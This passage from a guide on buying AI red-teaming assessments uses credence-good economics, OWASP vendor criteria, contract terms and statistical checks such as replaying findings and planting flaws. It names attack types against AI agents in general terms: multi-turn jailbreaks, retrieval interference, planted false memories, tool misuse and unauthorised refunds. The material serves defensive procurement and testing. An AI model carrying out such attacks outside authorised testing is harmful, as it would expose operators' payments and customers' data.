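The market hasn't collapsed as it does in Akerlof's extreme case. The number of UK firms selling AI security is growing quickly, but that growth isn't evidence about the quality of their tests. Akerlof describes guarantees, brand names and licensing as three institutions that can keep such markets from collapsing. A brand name works because customers stop buying from a brand that gives them poor quality, but they can do this only if they recognize the poor quality.

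### Assessments as credence goods

Customers may never learn how good a security assessment was. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter distinguish goods by when buyers learn their quality. People can inspect clothes before they buy them, and they find out about a wine by drinking it. With a credence good, such as a car repair or an operation, the customer may not know even afterwards whether it was the right one. If a retailer has its AI assistant assessed and nobody attacks the assistant for a year, the retailer still doesn't know whether the assessment was any good.

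*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways experts can exploit a customer who knows less than they do. Undertreatment means selling a cheap service to someone who needs an expensive one, such as a jailbreak scan for an assistant that issues refunds. Overtreatment is the reverse, such as a long red-team exercise for a chatbot that only gives opening hours. Overcharging means billing for work that wasn't done, such as charging for a manual test but running only a scan.

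Some evidence suggests that customers' ignorance matters in other trades. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Ke, Hui and Yue (2013), in *Information Security as a Credence Good*, apply the idea to firms that run other companies' security. Such a firm may exaggerate a client's risks and overcharge without working hard to reduce those risks.

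In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market itself gives experts a reason to be honest if three conditions hold:

1. Customers are alike.
2. Having one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it would cost so much more that customers stay with the same one.
3. Customers can verify which service they received, or the expert is liable if it was inadequate.

AI security assessments don't meet the first two conditions. Products differ widely, and the retailer can easily take an assessor's findings to its own contractor. Liability is weak too, because a later break-in doesn't prove that the test was careless. But the buyer can make the work easier to verify by asking for a complete log of attacks and answers. This serves the same purpose as Dulleck and Kerschbamer's opening advice to ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the car.

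A log has limits, however. In a laboratory experiment, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that making sellers liable had a large effect on how well the market worked, while letting buyers verify the service had at most a small effect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model also excludes cases where nobody can observe how much effort went into the diagnosis, and effort is most of what the retailer is paying for. The retailer could see from the log that the assessor sent only a stock list of prompts, but not that a better tester would have thought of the attack that works.

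### What buyers and testers report

The most detailed interviews with buyers are about conventional tests. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) worked with the British Standards Institution and interviewed 54 people in the UK who sold, bought or oversaw penetration tests and similar services. One client said "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert".

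Providers didn't agree on what a penetration test was. Some didn't exploit flaws by default and instead described what an attacker could probably do. None of the 32 providers followed a single published method. They blamed clients for choosing mainly on price and not understanding their own needs, and one said clients wanted "a tick in the box" and resented any findings.

Some clients had a reason to prefer a weak test. Several organisations that needed a test to connect to a government network said that others in their position deliberately narrowed its scope, because the scheme was punitive about any problems found. Two testing firms had heard the same. A retailer that needs a clean report for a business customer could similarly leave its AI system's refund tool out of the test.

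The survey behind tl;dr sec's guide had more than 100 respondents, who together had bought about 1,300 assessments and sold more than 25,000. Buyers had more confidence in the average vendor than sellers did. The guide favors the sellers' view on the grounds that they are better qualified to judge. That is plausible, but sellers also have an interest in thinking poorly of their competitors.

Much less is known about people who buy AI security assessments. DSIT surveyed providers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews with people who had developed red-teaming methods, many of whom had released datasets or papers. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on 15 formal interviews with red teamers, several of them university researchers. Neither study was designed to find out whether paying clients were satisfied or whether any satisfaction was justified.

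### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published on 4 February 2026, is the main public attempt to help these buyers. It covers both consultancies and automated tools.

OWASP sorts products into simple and advanced systems. Simple systems include chatbots, internal assistants and applications that retrieve documents. Help Net Security reports that OWASP expects a vendor to attack these over several turns of conversation, play different characters, and try to interfere with retrieval. Advanced systems use tools, pass messages between agents, or connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. For these, a vendor should also be able to plant false memories and try to make an ordinary user's agent run an administrator's tool.

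The German testing firm usd criticises this division in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026). The firm points out that even an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. The retailer's assistant, for example, looks like a chatbot on a help page but can pay out money. A buyer can avoid the problem by classifying a product according to what its permissions allow it to do.

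OWASP's "green flags" for a vendor include tests that others can reproduce, custom attacks that produce new findings, reports that explain the effect on the business, and a person who verifies every severe finding. The "red flags" include promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that look only at the model's output.

Red flags are easier for buyers to use than signs of good work. Anyone can spot a brochure's promise of complete coverage, which no assessor can keep, but recognising a new finding requires knowing what the standard tools already find.

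OWASP also recommends numerical measures, and several of them have the same faults as attack success rates. The second column below lists what a buyer needs to know to interpret each measure.

| Measure | What the buyer needs with it |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak success rate | Tries per goal, and the judge's error rates |
| Guardrail bypass rate | Whether the attackers adapted to this guardrail |
| Hallucination frequency | Which questions the testers asked, and who checked the answers |
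| Unsafe tool-call rate | What the rate is a share of, and whether other software rejected the calls |
| Coverage of MCP misuse | The list of tools and permissions that counts as 100% |

An unsafe tool-call rate, for example, could be a share of calls or of conversations. Tool-use measures do have an advantage over jailbreak rates, because assessors can use the software's own records instead of a judge.

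OWASP warns against scores whose calculation the vendor won't explain. It also wants logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack, and a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system) for tests that could delete or change something. Buyers should ask how long the vendor keeps their data, who can see it, and whether it goes to another company's model. These questions matter for the retailer because an assessor's log may contain both customers' messages and working instructions for stealing refunds.

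### How far to trust the criteria

The OWASP project that published the criteria depends partly on sponsorship from sellers. OWASP (2026) lists F5, NeuralTrust and Straiker among the project's new sponsors, and CalypsoAI, Lakera and Pangea among earlier ones that larger companies have since bought. Straiker's chief architect, Modalavalasa, describes himself as an active contributor to the project, though not specifically to this document.

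Sellers know the subject, so their involvement isn't a fault in itself, but it could tilt the criteria towards features that software companies already offer, such as running tests automatically whenever a developer changes the product. usd complains that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and neglects the websites, apps and servers around an AI product. usd has an interest too, because it sells manual tests of whole systems. Still, some of the criteria are inconvenient for software sellers, including the warnings about one-click testing and unexplained scores.

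Sellers quickly began using the criteria in their marketing. Noma Security published "Noma x OWASP: The Ultimate Red Team Playbook" on 6 March, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP agentic AI red teaming raises the bar for AI security*. Five days later, Airia claimed in *Prevent AI Agent Failures Before They Impact Your Business* (2026) that it delivers the outcomes OWASP's framework requires. Its evidence consists of short success stories about unnamed clients. Publishing a checklist reduces some of its value because weak sellers can learn to give the right answers, except on criteria that require records of actual work.

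Nobody appears to have shown that vendors who score well on the criteria find more flaws. The criteria are advice from experienced people. A buyer can reasonably use them to eliminate bad vendors, but they are a weaker basis for ranking the rest.

### Checks before signing

A buyer can ask for a redacted sample report. It shows what the assessor considers a finished finding, and whether the testers traced an attack beyond the chat window to a tool or a customer's data. But the assessor will choose one of its best reports, and even an accurate report omits the flaws its testers missed.

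The person who produced the sample may also not be the one who does the buyer's assessment. Schellman, which sells penetration tests, says that ten teams testing the same scope may all return different findings, largely because their experience and methods differ. It suggests asking for a guarantee that at least one tester taking part has tested live systems for two years or more. For the retailer's assistant, it is more useful to ask whether that person has tested agents that can spend money.

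*AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), from the security consultancy RockCyber, offers a shorter test than OWASP's. RockCyber asks whether the assessor will test the system or only the model, and whether someone else could reproduce every finding from its record. It also asks whether the two sides wrote down beforehand which findings would block a release, and whether those findings show that the product is unfit for its purpose. RockCyber warns that a company setting the threshold after seeing the results will move it to meet the launch date.

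The retailer might decide in advance that any unauthorised refund blocks the launch but a rude answer doesn't. It then can't dismiss a £5 unauthorised refund as trivial once the marketing campaign has begun.

The contract should settle several other matters:

- **Scope.** It should name the refund tool, the retrieval index and the stored memory, and list what the assessor will leave out. The list of omissions lets the retailer buy the missing tests elsewhere, though it says nothing about how well the assessor tests the rest.
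- **Exploitation.** Knowles and colleagues found that some firms don't exploit flaws by default, so the contract should say whether testers will try to make a refund go through in a copy of the payment system.
- **Permission.** The retailer rents its model, and the developer's terms may forbid attacks on it. RockCyber cites researchers who found that AI companies had suspended the accounts of people testing their products in good faith. A suspension halfway through would end the test and might take the live assistant offline.
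- **Records.** The retailer should receive the complete log, including failed attacks, and the assessor should delete its own copy by an agreed date.
- **Retesting.** The price should include a second test after repairs, with some attacks that the contractor hasn't seen.

The experiment on credence goods suggests that a guarantee would help more than any of these terms, but it is hard to write one for security because no sensible assessor would promise that nobody will ever break in. A narrower promise is more realistic, and it would still make careless work cost the assessor money. For example, the assessor might return part of its fee if, within three months, another firm testing the same version of the product obtains an unauthorised refund by a route that the first report listed as tested.

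### Checks on the findings

After the test, the retailer can replay some of the findings. To make this possible, RockCyber recommends that each finding's record include the exact input, the system's version and settings, the full output, the tester's access and the type of harm.

The retailer should choose the sample at random. If it replays 20 of 400 findings and all 20 reproduce, the 95% confidence interval for the share of findings that are real runs from about 83% to 100%. A finding that fails to reproduce once may still be real, so the contractor should replay it several times before rejecting it.

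Repeat runs matter at least as much for attacks the assessor recorded as failures. An attack that succeeds 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. For serious harms such as stolen refunds, the report should therefore give the number of failed runs as well as the verdict.

Replaying findings catches false alarms but not missed flaws. A second assessor can help estimate those, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first assessor finds a flaws, the second finds b, and m flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

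a × b / m.

Suppose the first assessor finds eight flaws, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found ten different flaws, so about two remain undiscovered.

The method assumes that the assessors work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Two firms that use the same free scanner will find the same flaws, and any two firms will tend to find the easy ones. Both problems increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so the retailer should read it as "probably at least two more". The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. If only one flaw had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been 48.

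A second full assessment doubles the cost. The retailer could instead hire another firm to spend two days testing only the refund tool, without showing that firm the first report. If the second firm quickly finds a serious flaw in a part of the tool that the first firm called secure, the retailer has good reason to doubt the rest of the first report.

### Planting flaws

The most direct check is to plant flaws in a copy of the product, as Rahaman and colleagues did to test scanners. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes a small experiment of this kind with human testers. Its author built a login form with two serious flaws that automated tools wouldn't recognise, then hired seven freelancers from an online marketplace for $20 to $400 each.

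Five testers found neither of the two flaws. One, who charged $40, found a way past the login but misidentified the cause. The most expensive tester found the other flaw. Two thought they had broken into the server when they had only reached a decoy, and one ran a malicious script that the author had left in the page.

All seven testers had overwhelmingly positive reviews. Their earlier customers had presumably received a report on time and, as is typical with a credence good, could not tell what it left out. The experiment involved seven cheap testers and one contrived web form, so we can infer little from it about firms that charge thousands to test AI products. But it does show that satisfied customers are poor evidence of a thorough security test.

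The retailer could plant ten flaws in a copy of its assistant that contains only made-up customer data. It might let one customer's account retrieve another's complaints, remove the refund limit from the payment software, or allow a false note to stay in the assistant's memory. The flaws should vary in difficulty. Testers should be able to reach each flaw without finding another first, because otherwise a tester who missed one would miss both.

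Suppose the assessor finds seven of the ten. Its detection rate in this test is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. An assessor who finds 35% of such flaws in the long run would find seven or more out of ten in nearly 3% of tests. One who finds 93% would find seven or fewer about as often. The interval narrows slowly as the number of flaws rises:

| Flaws found | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate |
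|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |

Ten flaws are too few to rank good assessors. If two firms both find 55% of flaws in the long run, their scores will still differ by three or more flaws in about a quarter of ten-flaw tests. But ten are enough to expose a very bad assessor, because one that finds none of them probably has a detection rate below 31%.

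These intervals account only for chance and assume that the planted flaws resemble the real ones, which they may not. Whoever plants them can include only flaws they already understand, while the retailer most needs help with those it hasn't thought of. An assessor that suspects a trial may also work harder than usual. The retailer can reduce that effect by planting two or three flaws in the copy it provides for the real assessment and keeping a sealed list of them to open afterwards. If the contractor plants the flaws, it also has to remove them before launch.

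### Reading a summary page

Many buyers discuss only the first page of a report. Suppose the retailer's first page has three lines: "ASR 34%", "Risk: high" and "Guardrail recommended". The buyer should ask questions about each one.

| Line | Questions to ask | Why the answers matter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR 34% | 34% of what? How many tries did each goal get? Did a person read the successes? | The same tests could give a much lower rate per attempt, and some successes may be the judge's mistakes |
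| Risk: high | High for whom? Which finding would cost money or expose data? Who set the scale, and when? | A keylogger and a stolen refund may have the same rating |
| Guardrail recommended | Which findings would it stop? What else would stop them? Does the assessor sell it? | A limit in the payment software may be cheaper and more reliable |

Suppose the assessor answers that it tried to reach 100 goals, with up to 50 attempts at each, and that an automatic judge counted 34 as reached. A tester then read the assistant's responses and confirmed 12. In ten of those 12 cases, the assistant only wrote something forbidden. In one it revealed another customer's complaint, and in one it paid a £250 refund.

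An honest summary would instead read: "We reached 12 of 100 attack goals. Two are serious: a customer can read another customer's complaints, and the payment software accepts refunds above £100. Fix both before launch. We did not test stored memory or the upload form." The retailer can act on that without knowing what ASR stands for. It may still want a guardrail for the other ten goals, but it no longer has a reason to buy one before fixing the refund limit.

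### Standards, accreditation and published reports

A buyer who can't make these checks may look for an outside body that has made them. OWASP has done some of the groundwork by publishing version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard, a list of testable security controls that doesn't endorse any product. The retailer could name requirements from it in a contract, so that the assessor has to report on each one.

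Experience with OWASP's older verification standard for web applications suggests that testing firms will adopt such a standard only if clients ask for it. Knowles and colleagues found that most testing firms either hadn't heard of the OWASP standard or didn't care about it, and two had used it only because a client requested it. One provider said the industry would adopt it quickly if buyers wanted it.

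The new AI standards also overlap. SANS, a security training organisation, is working with the OWASP AI Exchange on MOSAIC, a group that coordinates these standards. Its first product links the terms and controls in different standards. This should eventually make two assessors' reports easier to compare, but it doesn't test the assessors.

RockCyber explains that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, considers AI red teaming part of ordinary software testing. It concludes that a company should treat an AI finding like any other defect by assigning it a severity, weighing it in the release decision and retesting after the repair. If the retailer already has a good process for findings on its website, it may not need a new one for AI findings.

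Accreditation is better established for conventional testers. In the UK, the government's CHECK scheme and the industry body CREST both approve testing firms after reviewing their testing methods. Pen Test Partners advertises both accreditations on the government's marketplace. But Knowles and colleagues found that clients often couldn't tell providers apart, even when some of the firms had CHECK or CREST approval. For an AI product, the retailer should ask whether the method the scheme reviewed covers retrieval and tool use, since a firm that is excellent at testing networks can be new to testing agents.

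Governments have begun to consider AI assessors specifically. In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which includes checks for bias and reliability as well as security. The government planned a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund. These steps could lead to a professional qualification, but the roadmap didn't create one.

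In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants' main lessons were to choose tests that suit the product's context, not to expect suitable test data to exist already, to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and to be careful when using AI to judge results. These lessons are useful to a buyer planning a test because they come from real products, but the pilot didn't measure which testing firms were best at finding flaws.

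Buyers can compare a seller's sample with published reports. Milliman built an AI agent, had the security company DeepKeep attack it, and published a summary of the test with a description of the agent and its defences. Readers can see what the testers were attacking, which they couldn't learn from a list of successful prompts. However, the agent was a demonstration with no paying client, and DeepKeep also sells protection for live AI systems.

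The consultancy Trail of Bits publishes many of its full reports on clients' conventional software. These reports typically state which version the consultants examined, how much time they had, what they couldn't cover and whether the client's fixes worked. A retailer can reasonably expect the same information from whoever tests its AI assistant.
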